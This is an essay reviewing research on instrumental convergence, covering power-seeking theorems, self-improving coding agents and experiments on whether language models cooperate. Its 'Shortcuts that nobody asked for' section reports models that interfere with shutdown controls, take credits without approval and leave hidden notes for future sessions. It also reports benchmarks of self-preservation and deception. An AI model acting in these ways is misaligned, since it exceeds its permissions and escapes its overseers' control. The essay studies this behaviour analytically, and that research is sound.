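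Rawls's negotiators resemble a system with a pending goal, since they must agree before they know what they will want from the agreement. Kant's argument is harder to apply to a seed AI, because it relies on limits that a seed AI is working to remove. It also has a gap, because by Sharadin's test, living among helpful rather than selfish people promotes most goals, but helping them in return rather than exploiting them may not.

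### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney notes that Gallow and Thorstad found a lack of support for the claim that agents will pursue power, but did not say they had refuted it. He thought there was something right about the claim and looked for a more general way to state it. The earlier theorems assume that an agent adds up rewards over time, or that its world has a particular structure. Tarsney instead uses decision trees of any finite size and lets the agent assign any utilities to the final outcomes. He chooses the agent's goals at random, treating all outcomes alike and excluding no range of utilities.

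In this setting he defends several definitions of power as convergent goals of different strengths. But he also proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank all the options an agent might face. Some pairs can't be ordered without knowing something about what the agent wants.

An invented example shows how this can happen. An agent will get one of three outcomes, *x*, *y* or *z*. If it does nothing, it gets *x*. If it makes a bid for power, it has a 20% chance of being able to choose the outcome. If the bid fails, it gets *y* or *z* with equal probability.

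Suppose first that each agent values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0. A third of the agents want *x* and should do nothing. An agent that wants *y* will get it with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 if it bids for power, and never if it doesn't. The same is true of an agent that wants *z*, so two thirds of the agents should bid.

Now suppose that each agent wants to *avoid* one outcome and is equally happy with the other two. Agents that want to avoid *x* should bid. But an agent that wants to avoid *y* will certainly avoid it by doing nothing, and has a 40% chance of getting *y* if it bids. The same is true for *z*, so two thirds of the agents should now do nothing.

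Both distributions treat the three outcomes alike, and both majorities remain if we add a small chance of every other possible goal. Not knowing what agents want therefore gives us no reason to use one distribution over the other, and without knowing which to use, we cannot say whether most agents would bid.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If the bid in the example is certain to succeed, every agent can get its favourite outcome by bidding, so none loses and the two thirds whose favourite is not *x* gain. If the bid has a 99% chance of success and utilities run from 0 to 1, with the favourite at 1, bidding is worth at least 0.99. Any agent that values *x* at less than 0.99 should then bid, so the prediction fails only for agents that are almost perfectly satisfied with what they already have.

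Tarsney counts cognitive enhancement as a way to gain power, so his result gives the claim about intelligence some support. An agent that could become more intelligent without giving anything up would never be worse off. But the engineers' system has to give up a month of chemistry and is far from absolute power, so it may well face options that can't be ranked by how much power they give. The same applies to an agreement that opens some options and closes others. The exception for agents close to absolute power also does little to support the claim about cooperation, because those agents have the least need of partners.

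### From a count of goals to a prediction

Thorstad agrees that agents would seek power in the sense used by Turner and colleagues, since that only means putting themselves in a better position to achieve their goals. An agent might do so to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. But he doubts the theorems show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

Thorstad's first challenge is that the theorems support the wrong step of the argument. Avoiding shutdown would explain why humans could not stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the AI would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would also gather resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad finds no extended argument for this.

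Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count options. In the earlier example, shutdown leads to one final state and survival to 999 others. He proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 9,000 states and every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the best state has a 9,000/9,999 ≈ 90% chance of being in Dreamland.

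If agents really would choose an option because it leads to many states that differ only in how the agent counts sheep, designers could easily make them harmless. If a clever agent would instead see that these states are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, including whether it would avoid shutdown.

The number of options open to an agent can also be a poor measure of what it gains from intelligence or gives up by cooperating. A month of general study might make thousands of new results possible, but this is worth little if the engineers would regard nearly all of them as equivalent failed drugs. Similarly, a contract that rules out a thousand ways of cheating may hardly restrict an agent that would only ever have used one of them.

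The last challenge concerns the shuffling of rewards. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. If we swap these numbers, he becomes a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most of the possible swaps favour some crime. But a longer list does not make it any more likely that he could have become a criminal. Similarly, he argues that what an AI will want depends on how it learns and on its training, and that we learn little about either by counting swapped values.

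This objection is strong when an AI already has a goal from training, but weaker when its goal has not yet been chosen, because some of the swaps are then real possibilities. The engineers may choose the drug or the port, though counting the swaps does not show how likely each one is.

Thorstad also argues that language models understand human values too well to make crude mistakes about their goals. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked if it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. The answer shows that the model could recognise the values at stake, but it is much weaker evidence of what a system would do over months of work on a real goal.

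Concern for others can also limit an agent that does want power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which may seek power without obliterating all their rivals because they care at least a little about the people living there. Such concern makes peaceful dealings more likely because the agent's final goals then include other people's welfare. The comparison does not show that cooperation is useful for agents without such a goal.

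### Whether an agent must keep its goal

Gallow supported Bostrom's claim that agents tend to preserve their goals because doing so makes them more likely to achieve those goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that even this claim is mistaken. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, they argue, so abandoning it is not a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has.

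Suppose you have a plane ticket to visit your sister. Tearing it up is irrational if you still want to go, but not if you have already stopped wanting to, because at no point did you have the goal and fail to pursue it.

This is convincing for an ordinary change of mind, but less so when you choose the change yourself. Suppose you could take a pill tonight that would remove your wish to see your sister. You still want to see her while you are deciding, and taking the pill would make a visit less likely. Sia faces this kind of choice when someone offers to change her desires, which is why she can be biased against accepting in Gallow's model.

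The engineers' system does not need to settle this question, because it gives up nothing when it receives its task. But if the system had picked up a provisional goal during the month, such as learning as much as possible, the timing problem would be reassuring, because dropping that goal when the engineers returned would not be irrational.

An agent that may drop its goal has less reason to improve itself for that goal. If self-improvement sets the goal back by 5 units now, then advances it by 1 unit a week, the agent gains by keeping the goal for ten weeks but loses if it keeps it for only four. A system that does not yet know its goal can avoid this loss, because it improves itself for whatever task it will have.

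The objection creates a problem for cooperation. Bostrom suggested that an agent could win its partners' trust by making it a final goal to honour its commitments. If an agent can abandon a final goal without being irrational, its partners cannot rely on its rationality to preserve that goal. They would need some other guarantee, such as a design the agent cannot alter or a penalty it cannot escape.

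### Many values instead of one

These critics all still describe an agent by a set of goals or a utility function. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) doubts that any realistic agent could have a complete one.

Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences and points out how quickly they multiply. Someone buying a product may care about its price, safety, beauty, reliability and effect on the environment, and may also want to support the shop. It is hard to score a product on even one of these criteria and harder to say how much each should count, and the criteria also affect each other. With 24 criteria and ten possible scores for each, there are 10²⁴ combinations to evaluate. Heylighen follows the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who described achieving a goal as keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits instead of maximizing one number.

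Heylighen concludes that a realistic utility function is physically impossible to compute, and that this rules out the convergence of instrumental values. An intelligence without values to determine what is relevant would face a hopelessly large search. Language models avoid this because they learn human values along with human knowledge, so he thinks the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. He adds that, unlike organisms, they have no drive of their own to survive or compete for resources, and that they get their goals from users' prompts.

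His conclusion about convergence is too strong. A chess program cannot examine every possible game either, but it still plays better with more computing power and better rules of thumb. If anything, an agent that cannot calculate everything has more use for intelligence than one that can. His picture does weaken the case for seeking intelligence without limit, because an agent that wants to keep its variables within certain ranges can stop once they are all there.

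The lack of a drive matters more for the seed AI. A language model waiting for its next prompt may have no goal, rather than a pending one, and so no reason to prepare. The engineers avoid this problem by telling their system to prepare, but its work during the month then comes from their instruction and not from any drive that comes with intelligence.

Heylighen sees more reason to hope for cooperation than the convergence arguments give. A system that has absorbed human values might treat people fairly even if it has nothing to gain. But it would have learned this disposition from people, so a system that learned from different material might lack it.

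### Replies that do without random goals

*The Veto Variable* avoids objections to the goal distribution by deriving an incentive from premises that don't involve one. But it concedes to Gallow that knowing an incentive's direction without its size is not enough to make a prediction. The size matters for self-improvement because the engineers' system has to compare a month of general study with a month of chemistry.

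Another response replaces the random draw with competition. A contributor to LessWrong accepted that minds with almost any goal are possible, but argued that they are not equally likely to last. Among agents that improve themselves and compete, those whose goals lead them to become more intelligent, keep their options open and understand the world better should gradually displace the rest. Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal resources. The first increases its resources by 5% a year and the second, which invests more in its own intelligence, by 8%. After 50 years the second group will have about four times as much as the first, even if none of its agents valued intelligence for its own sake.

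Critics answered that this does not contradict the orthogonality thesis, which already allows competition to favour some designs. They also pointed out that a singleton, a single ruler of everything, has no competitors. The contributor replied that even a singleton would have to deal with errors, a hostile environment and conflicts among its own parts, and that if it stagnated, selection would resume among the pieces. His examples included Rome and the British Empire, but both had rivals, and a singleton might need only enough intelligence to keep itself going.

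Selection also favours intelligence less than the argument suggests. Bacteria have survived billions of years of competition with very little intelligence, because they reproduce quickly and need few resources. An AI that needs few resources to copy itself might likewise spread faster than one that uses its resources to become more intelligent. Competition can also favour cooperation, if groups of AIs that keep their agreements produce more than groups that don't, and if they can stop cheats from sharing the gains.

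The engineers' system has no rivals during its month of preparation, but it may still be a product of selection. Suppose the engineers built a hundred versions and kept the one that did best in their tests. If every test was a puzzle for a single machine, they selected for skill at solving problems alone. If half the tests required an agreement with another machine, they also selected for negotiation. If a version could score higher by breaking its agreements without the engineers noticing, they may have selected for that too.

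## What self-improving AI systems have shown about intelligence, 2023–2026

The theorems and the objections to them concern hypothetical agents. Researchers have since built programs that rewrite their own code, and several have become much better at their tasks by doing so. Whether these programs are evidence about a system that does not know its future goals depends on what their designers told them to optimise, whether they knew their later tasks in advance, and whether they chose to improve their general ability.

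### A machine that changes only what it can prove

The theoretical ancestor of these programs is the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described it as a computer that may rewrite any part of its software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its initial software has two parts. One works on whatever problem the machine faces. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself, the environment and a utility function *u*. A typical choice for *u* is the expected total of future reward,

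*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)],

where *r* is the reward at each step and *T* is the end of the machine's life. The machine switches to a new program when it finds a proof that switching now brings higher utility than leaving its software alone.

If the system leaves its software alone, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. A rewrite therefore has to be better than waiting as well as better than the present program, and *u* also counts computation time. Sharadin thought claims about useful means should spell out this comparison with alternatives.

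The machine needs a utility function to change itself. If *u* is constant, no rewrite can raise it, so the machine never changes, like InertBot. A goal that has not been chosen yet is easier to handle. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) gives the example of a utility function that adds up reward over a sequence of tasks, and designers could assign probabilities to the possible tasks. If the drug and the port were equally likely, the machine would again choose general self-improvement, provided it could prove the advantage before the month ended.

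According to the same 2007 account, the best rewrite may delete the proof searcher, the part of the machine that makes self-improvement possible. The machine could do this if it predicted no further use for improving itself.

In practice, the machine would hardly ever change, because it must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove. For example, an extra testing tool might help a program in one setting and hinder it in another, and nobody knows how to prove in advance which will happen.

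### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. Its system improves a coding agent, a program that gives a language model software problems and tools to solve them. The agent can rewrite the code around the model, such as its instructions, tools and working methods, but not the model itself. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

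The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive, which at first contains only the original agent. A high test score raises an agent's chance of being the parent, and having many children lowers it, but the chance never falls to zero.
2. The parent studies records of its own performance on a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
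4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on one of the benchmarks, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models' training data probably included SWE-bench problems, but this alone does not explain the gain, because the first and last agents used the same model.

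Most of the agents' new features were practical, such as viewing only part of a file, making several attempts at a problem, and having a second model choose the best attempt. The archive also mattered, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line of agents.

In another comparison, the original agent wrote all the changes, even as its descendants improved, and progress tapered off quickly. This suggests that the agents were getting better at improving agents as well as at solving benchmark tasks.

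Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents under conditions that they had not met during the search:

| What changed | Original agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model: o3-mini** | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| **Language model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| **Benchmark: from SWE-bench to Polyglot** | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| **Benchmark: from Polyglot to SWE-bench** | 20.0% | 24.5% |

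An agent that had practised only on Python tasks did about as well in other programming languages as one that had practised on all of them. This supports the claim that self-improvement is useful for tasks a system does not know about in advance, although all of these tasks involved programming.

The researchers told the agents to improve, judged them by a coding score and fixed the rule for choosing parents. The agents chose which feature to add but could not spend their time on anything else, so the experiment does not show that they sought general ability.

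Programming also favours systems that rewrite themselves, because editing their own code is a programming task. A system that practised negotiation or chemistry would not automatically get better at rewriting itself.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

A good programmer may still be a poor ancestor. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own benchmark score predicted the success of its descendants only weakly. They proposed judging an agent by its *clade*, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. The value of an agent *a* is then

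CMP(*a*) = E[max *U*(*a*′)],

where *U* is performance on the benchmark and the maximum runs over every agent *a*′ in the clade when the search ends. CMP stands for "clade-metaproductivity". Nobody can observe it in advance, so the system estimates it from the share of tests that the clade has passed so far.

In an invented example, agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 4 and 5. Agent B passes 4, but its two children pass 6 and 8. A's clade has therefore passed 15 of 30 tests, or 50%, and B's has passed 18 of 30, or 60%. A rule based on an agent's own score favours A as a parent, while the clade rule favours B.

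On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with later success, compared with 0.29 for the score that the Darwin Gödel Machine used. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.38. Better predictions led to somewhat better agents. Both methods started from 40% on the 60 tasks, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine needed less than half as much processor time, partly because it could test some agents while others were still writing code.

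Wang and colleagues point out that an ideal search might first improve the ability to self-improve, neglecting benchmark performance until later. This is very close to saying that intelligence should come first. Whether that order is best depends on how much time is left. Suppose an ordinary edit adds 2 points to the final score, while an edit that improves the agent's editing adds nothing by itself but makes each later edit worth 3 points. With *b* edits left, making only ordinary edits adds 2*b* points, and improving the editing first adds 3(*b* − 1). With ten edits left, that is 20 points against 27. With three left, the two plans are equal, and with two left, the agent should work directly on its score.

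In this example, the agent improves itself first and then stops, so the example supports the claim that self-improvement takes priority, but not that it continues without limit. The example also assumes, as Wang and colleagues state explicitly, that only the final agent's performance is rewarded. This assumption fits the engineers' system during its month of preparation, but not Omohundro's chess robot.

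The Huxley-Gödel Machine comes closer than its predecessor to optimising the capacity for later improvement. But it does so only to improve performance on a known set of coding tasks. The researchers' search rule takes later improvements into account, while the agents in the search tree only write the next edit.

### Improving first and learning the task later

Both systems rely on the overlap between coding and self-modification. To avoid this reliance, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes improvements in a single program that can edit all of its own code. The part that proposes improvements received its own code, its past results and the number of rounds left, and was told to modify any part of the code.

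The researchers first ran the system on two tasks together. It had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and to write reward functions, which are rules for scoring a robot's behaviour, to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk. After 100 rounds, the score on new papers had risen from 0 to 0.71. The original program scored 0 because it failed to answer in the required format, so some of the gain came from learning that format.

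The program had practised only on writing reward functions that made the robot walk. In the final test, it had to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible, which works best if the robot jumps. The program's score on this test rose from 0.06 to 0.37.

Another experiment is closer to the engineers' month of preparation. The researchers took a program that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and gave it a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They froze the part of the program that makes improvements and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The best graders scored 0.63, up from 0. When the researchers used the original version of that part instead, the typical score after 50 attempts was still 0.

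The researchers transferred the two parts separately to find out what had carried over. The evolved improving part alone produced a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for the evolved task-solving part alone. During the earlier tasks, the system had built a record of how each version performed and a memory for notes on what had worked. Neither tool was specific to papers or robots, so both remained useful for mathematics.

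This is good evidence that a system can improve in a general way before it learns its next task. The size of the benefit is less certain. The original grader again scored 0 because of a formatting failure, so an improving part that fixed the format could raise the score a lot at once. When the researchers let both programs continue to improve all their parts for 200 rounds, the original reached 0.61 and the evolved one 0.64, a difference that was not statistically significant. The preparation seems to have given the evolved program a head start more than a higher final score, though a head start may be enough for a system with a deadline.

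The program built a memory without being told to, which is the nearest any of these systems came to choosing general ability. It built tools that helped with tasks involving papers and robots, and those tools turned out to help with other tasks too. It had no indication that a mathematics task was coming, so it was not preparing for one. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that its progress was self-accelerating, and they kept the language models and the evaluation procedure fixed.

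### Trying the task before improving

A system that already has its task can find out whether it needs to improve. *Organon* (2026) describes agents that can modify themselves while working on scientific and programming problems. They first did so after a median of four attempts, and never later than the eighth.

Whether the revisions were worth making depended on the problem. In seven runs, the original agents could not improve on the starting program, so all progress came after they revised themselves. In some others, the first few attempts brought most of the improvement. In a circle-packing problem, for example, three attempts raised the sum of the circles' radii from 0.96 to 2.60. An agent that improved itself first would have saved time in the seven runs but probably wasted time on the circle-packing problem.

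A few quick attempts at a task can therefore show whether self-improvement deserves priority. A system that does not yet know its goal cannot try its real task, but it could try samples of the tasks it expects. If it already designs drugs well but runs ports badly, it has learned something about which skills to spend the month improving.

Other recent designs place narrow limits on what a system may change. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a language model proposes one edit at a time and has to state the evidence for it and the failures it should fix. A protected part of the program then tests the new version on two sets of tasks. It rejects the edit if performance on either set falls by more than 0.03, or if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much to run. If the gain is larger than 0.3, the edit has to wait for human review.

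The cost limit lets this system reject greater ability when it is too expensive, but the designers set that limit, so it reflects their judgment of what ability is worth. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), a judge compares pairs of agents before their tests have finished, and these comparisons help decide which agents become parents. This makes the search faster, but the standard of improvement still comes from outside the agents.

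### Whether improvement pays for more improvement

In Yudkowsky's early theory, an AI had reason to put intelligence first if each gain in intelligence led to another at least as large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to AI research as a whole. It describes progress as feedback loops and shows that acceleration depends on the *elasticities* around each loop, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

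Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 10% improvement in AI raises the output of AI research by 5% (an elasticity of 0.5), and that a 10% rise in research output improves AI by 8% (an elasticity of 0.8). The product of the two elasticities is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so an initial improvement of 10% leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total of 10/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 17%. If the product were 1.1, the successive gains would be 10%, 11% and 12.1%, and they would keep growing.

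Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation with existing data that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. Self-improvement can still be worthwhile when the product is below one, since 17% is better than 10%. But the returns shrink, and other kinds of preparation eventually become more valuable.

They also distinguish narrow from broad ability, since an AI could get better at benchmarks of AI research without getting better at most other valuable work. Only broad improvement would be much use to a system that does not yet know whether it will be asked to design a drug or settle a fishing dispute. A strong feedback loop in AI research would therefore not by itself show that such a system should enter it.

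*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI and the more productive research that results. If the delay is a year, the improvement cannot help a system whose task arrives in a month. The model also treats the thing that improves as a whole research system, including the processes for evaluating and training successors, and people may still do much of this work. People may therefore be the ones who decide to put more effort into improvement, and the model does not show whether an AI would decide this by itself.

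### Shortcuts that nobody asked for

Another approach is to give language models ordinary goals and see if they pursue instrumental ones without being told to. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office-like tasks in simulated computer systems. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In one task, an online service was about to slow down because it was short of money. The model could reduce the service's costs and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. In other tasks, the model could interfere with shutdown controls to keep its own machine running, or leave hidden notes for its future sessions.

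The models took a prohibited shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. Models took a shortcut in 4 of 210 trials when the official procedure worked, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked that procedure. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

In another comparison, the rules allowed the shortcut in both versions, but it was useful in only one. Making it useless lowered the rate at which models took it by 7.6 percentage points, to almost zero. This is evidence that at least some models took the shortcut because it helped, not just because it was available. It also fits the criticism that usefulness alone does not predict what a model will pursue, since models mostly did not take a useful shortcut when they had another way to succeed.

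None of the seven tasks offered self-improvement as a shortcut, and all of them gave the model a definite goal. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also caution that an action being useful in one task does not show that it is useful across different final goals.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 prompts about instrumental behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown, making copies of oneself and deceiving people. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Another language model judged whether each answer showed instrumental behaviour.

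The model's rate of instrumental behaviour was 25.0% after it learned from example answers and 38.2% after it learned from preferences between answers. The last stage of training rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The rate rose to 46.1% early in this stage, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, the rate was also lower at the end of this stage (22.4%) than after learning from examples (35.5%). More training to achieve results therefore did not steadily increase instrumental behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct mathematics gives a model little reason to gather resources or deceive anyone.

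These percentages are rough. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% when the rate was highest. Some of the prompts also lead the model towards the behaviour. In one, the model is organising a conference that climate sceptics may disrupt, and its instructions are to include "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". Its answer is poor evidence of what it would plan without that suggestion.

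Language models' answers to questions about instrumental goals are also hard to interpret, because their training text may well include the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom and stories in which machines resist shutdown. An answer such as "I would first make myself more intelligent" may come from reasoning that this would help or from continuing a familiar story, and it can look the same in either case.

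Conflicting instructions can also make a model appear to pursue an instrumental goal. A model told both to finish its work and to allow a shutdown may keep working only because it gave priority to the first instruction. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Rajamanoharan and Nanda raised this criticism of earlier evidence for self-preservation. The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is less open to either problem, because the rules allow both kinds of shortcut and the model has to act instead of describing what it would do.

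### Directed and chosen improvement

Improvement directed by developers is weak evidence about what an agent would choose. A breeder keeps the fastest greyhounds whether or not the dogs want to be fast. Similarly, the Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to select parents that score well at coding, even if none of them prefer higher scores. The results are evidence that self-improvement is useful, because they show that it can work and can help with new tasks. To learn whether an agent would pursue self-improvement or prioritize it, we would have to let the agent do something else instead.

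An experiment could do this by turning the engineers' month into a real choice. Researchers would give an agent a fixed amount of computing time and tell it the probabilities of several future tasks. They would later draw one task and judge the agent only on that, and the agent would know this. It could use the time to improve its general reasoning, learn skills for particular tasks or practise agreements with other agents, or it could leave the time unused. The researchers would measure in advance how much each kind of preparation helped and tell the agent the results.

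Changing the probabilities would then help to show whether an agent is planning or only repeating what it has read about intelligence. In the example with the drug and the port, general self-improvement gives a 0.6 chance of success. If the drug has probability *p*, chemistry gives a chance of 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which exceeds 0.6 once *p* is above about 57%. An agent that is planning should switch to chemistry near that point, or earlier if general self-improvement requires more resources, whereas one that is only repeating may still recommend self-improvement when the drug is almost certain.

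## Whether more capable models cooperate more, 2023–2026

The self-improving programs had no other agents to bargain with, so the evidence about cooperation comes from separate experiments in which language models play games where each player can gain at the others' expense.

If cooperation is a useful means to almost any goal, more capable agents should cooperate more when doing so serves their goals, and do it better. But in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with no contract, a capable and selfish agent should defect, so a low cooperation rate there can be a sign of good reasoning.

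*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that a superintelligence descended from language models would cooperate and would keep the human values in its training text. It argues that complex systems tend towards cooperation, and that defection works only for agents too limited to foresee its consequences. It lists three findings that would count against this view, including an experiment in which defection rises with intelligence.

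### Sharing a lake

Some early results fit the prediction well. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, had five agents fish in a simulated lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons.

If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the agents can keep fishing at that rate indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons, 40 remain and grow to 80. The next month 20 remain and grow to 40, and in the third month there are too few fish for everyone to take 12 tons. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

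GPT-4o kept the resource going for a full year in 53% of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never managed it. Even a selfish agent that cares about later months does better if the lake lasts, so many of these failures look like a lack of ability.

Piatti and colleagues tested the relevant skills separately. One test asked each model to choose a sustainable catch on its own, and the scores accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the models' resources lasted. But many of the models exhausted their resource in the first month, so this figure mostly reflects the difference between a few strong models and many weak ones.

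Talking also helped. Without discussions, the four most successful models overused the resource by 22% more. In another test, reminding each agent what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount made the resources last four months longer on average. The researchers describe this as a form of moral reasoning, in which you ask what would happen if everybody did the same. However, the reminder also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which they would otherwise have had to calculate.

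Cooperation was fragile even with the best model. When a newcomer told to maximize its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

### Giving to strangers

GPT-4o did much worse in a game where agents could not talk or meet the same partner twice. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave 12 copies of a model 10 units each. In every round, one agent in each pair could donate some of its units, and the other received twice that amount. Donors saw what the recipient had last given, so an agent could earn a reputation for generosity.

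After 12 rounds, the richest half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own, and joined the next generation. If everyone always gave everything away, the agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units each.

Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became richer on average, Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no reliable improvement, and GPT-4o agents gradually gave less. The Claude agents succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its units, versus 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society that starts below some threshold of generosity is bound to end in mutual defection.

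Claude's agents may have become more generous because new agents wrote more generous strategies than the ones they read, regardless of what had helped the survivors. The increase therefore doesn't establish that the agents discovered an advantage in generosity. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and say their data are consistent with it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the same problem in a different experiment by adding a neutral condition, which can show how strategies drift without selection.

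In one variant of the experiment, donors could also pay to reduce a recipient's wealth. Claude's agents used this punishment in 0.06% of encounters and tended to become richer than when it was unavailable. Gemini's agents used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. Punishment can support cooperation among people, but Gemini's agents lacked the skill to use it well.

Skill at one kind of game may not carry over to another. According to Vallinder and Hughes, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but less well in games where the players had to coordinate. Two ports face a coordination problem, for example, when both would gain from a common customs form but each prefers its own, and neither can solve it by being more selfish.

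### Models that reason before choosing

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which makes them better at mathematics and planning. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) asked whether this extra reasoning also makes them more cooperative.

One of the games was a public goods game for four players. Each player starts with 100 points and can keep them or put them into a pot, which is doubled and then split equally. If you put in your 100 points, you get only 50 of them back, whatever the others do, so you are better off keeping them. But all four players end with 200 points if everyone contributes, and with only 100 if nobody does.

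The researchers ran each game 100 times, with no repeat encounters. The models cooperated in this percentage of trials:

| Without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version** | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3 and R1** | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking** | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

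Cooperation fell in every family, which looks like the finding that would change the essay author's mind. But a selfish player should defect in both games, so the reasoning models may just have understood them better. This is still a problem for the essay's claim that an agent able to foresee every consequence would find cooperation the only rational choice, because a game with no later rounds may have no later consequence that rewards cooperation. Claude shows that a model can reason at length and still cooperate.

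In another test, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o break its decision into steps. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% with a single step to 33% with 15. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The content of the steps, and not only the extra time to think, may have made the model more selfish.

A repeated version of the game tests the prediction better because cooperating can benefit an agent there. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

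The researchers told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would repeat, so o1 had little reason at first to build a relationship. But it cooperated more over time when it played with GPT-4o.

### Paying to enforce a rule

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a way to make free-riding unprofitable. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, each receiving 20 tokens per round. In every round, they could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that did not. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

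The pot grew by a factor of 1.6 and was split equally among the group. If all seven joined the same group, a player who contributed nothing would gain

20 × (1 − 1.6/7) ≈ 15.4 tokens

compared with contributing everything. If each of the other six spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18. A small punishment from everyone is therefore enough to make contributing the better choice, though each player would prefer to leave the punishing to others.

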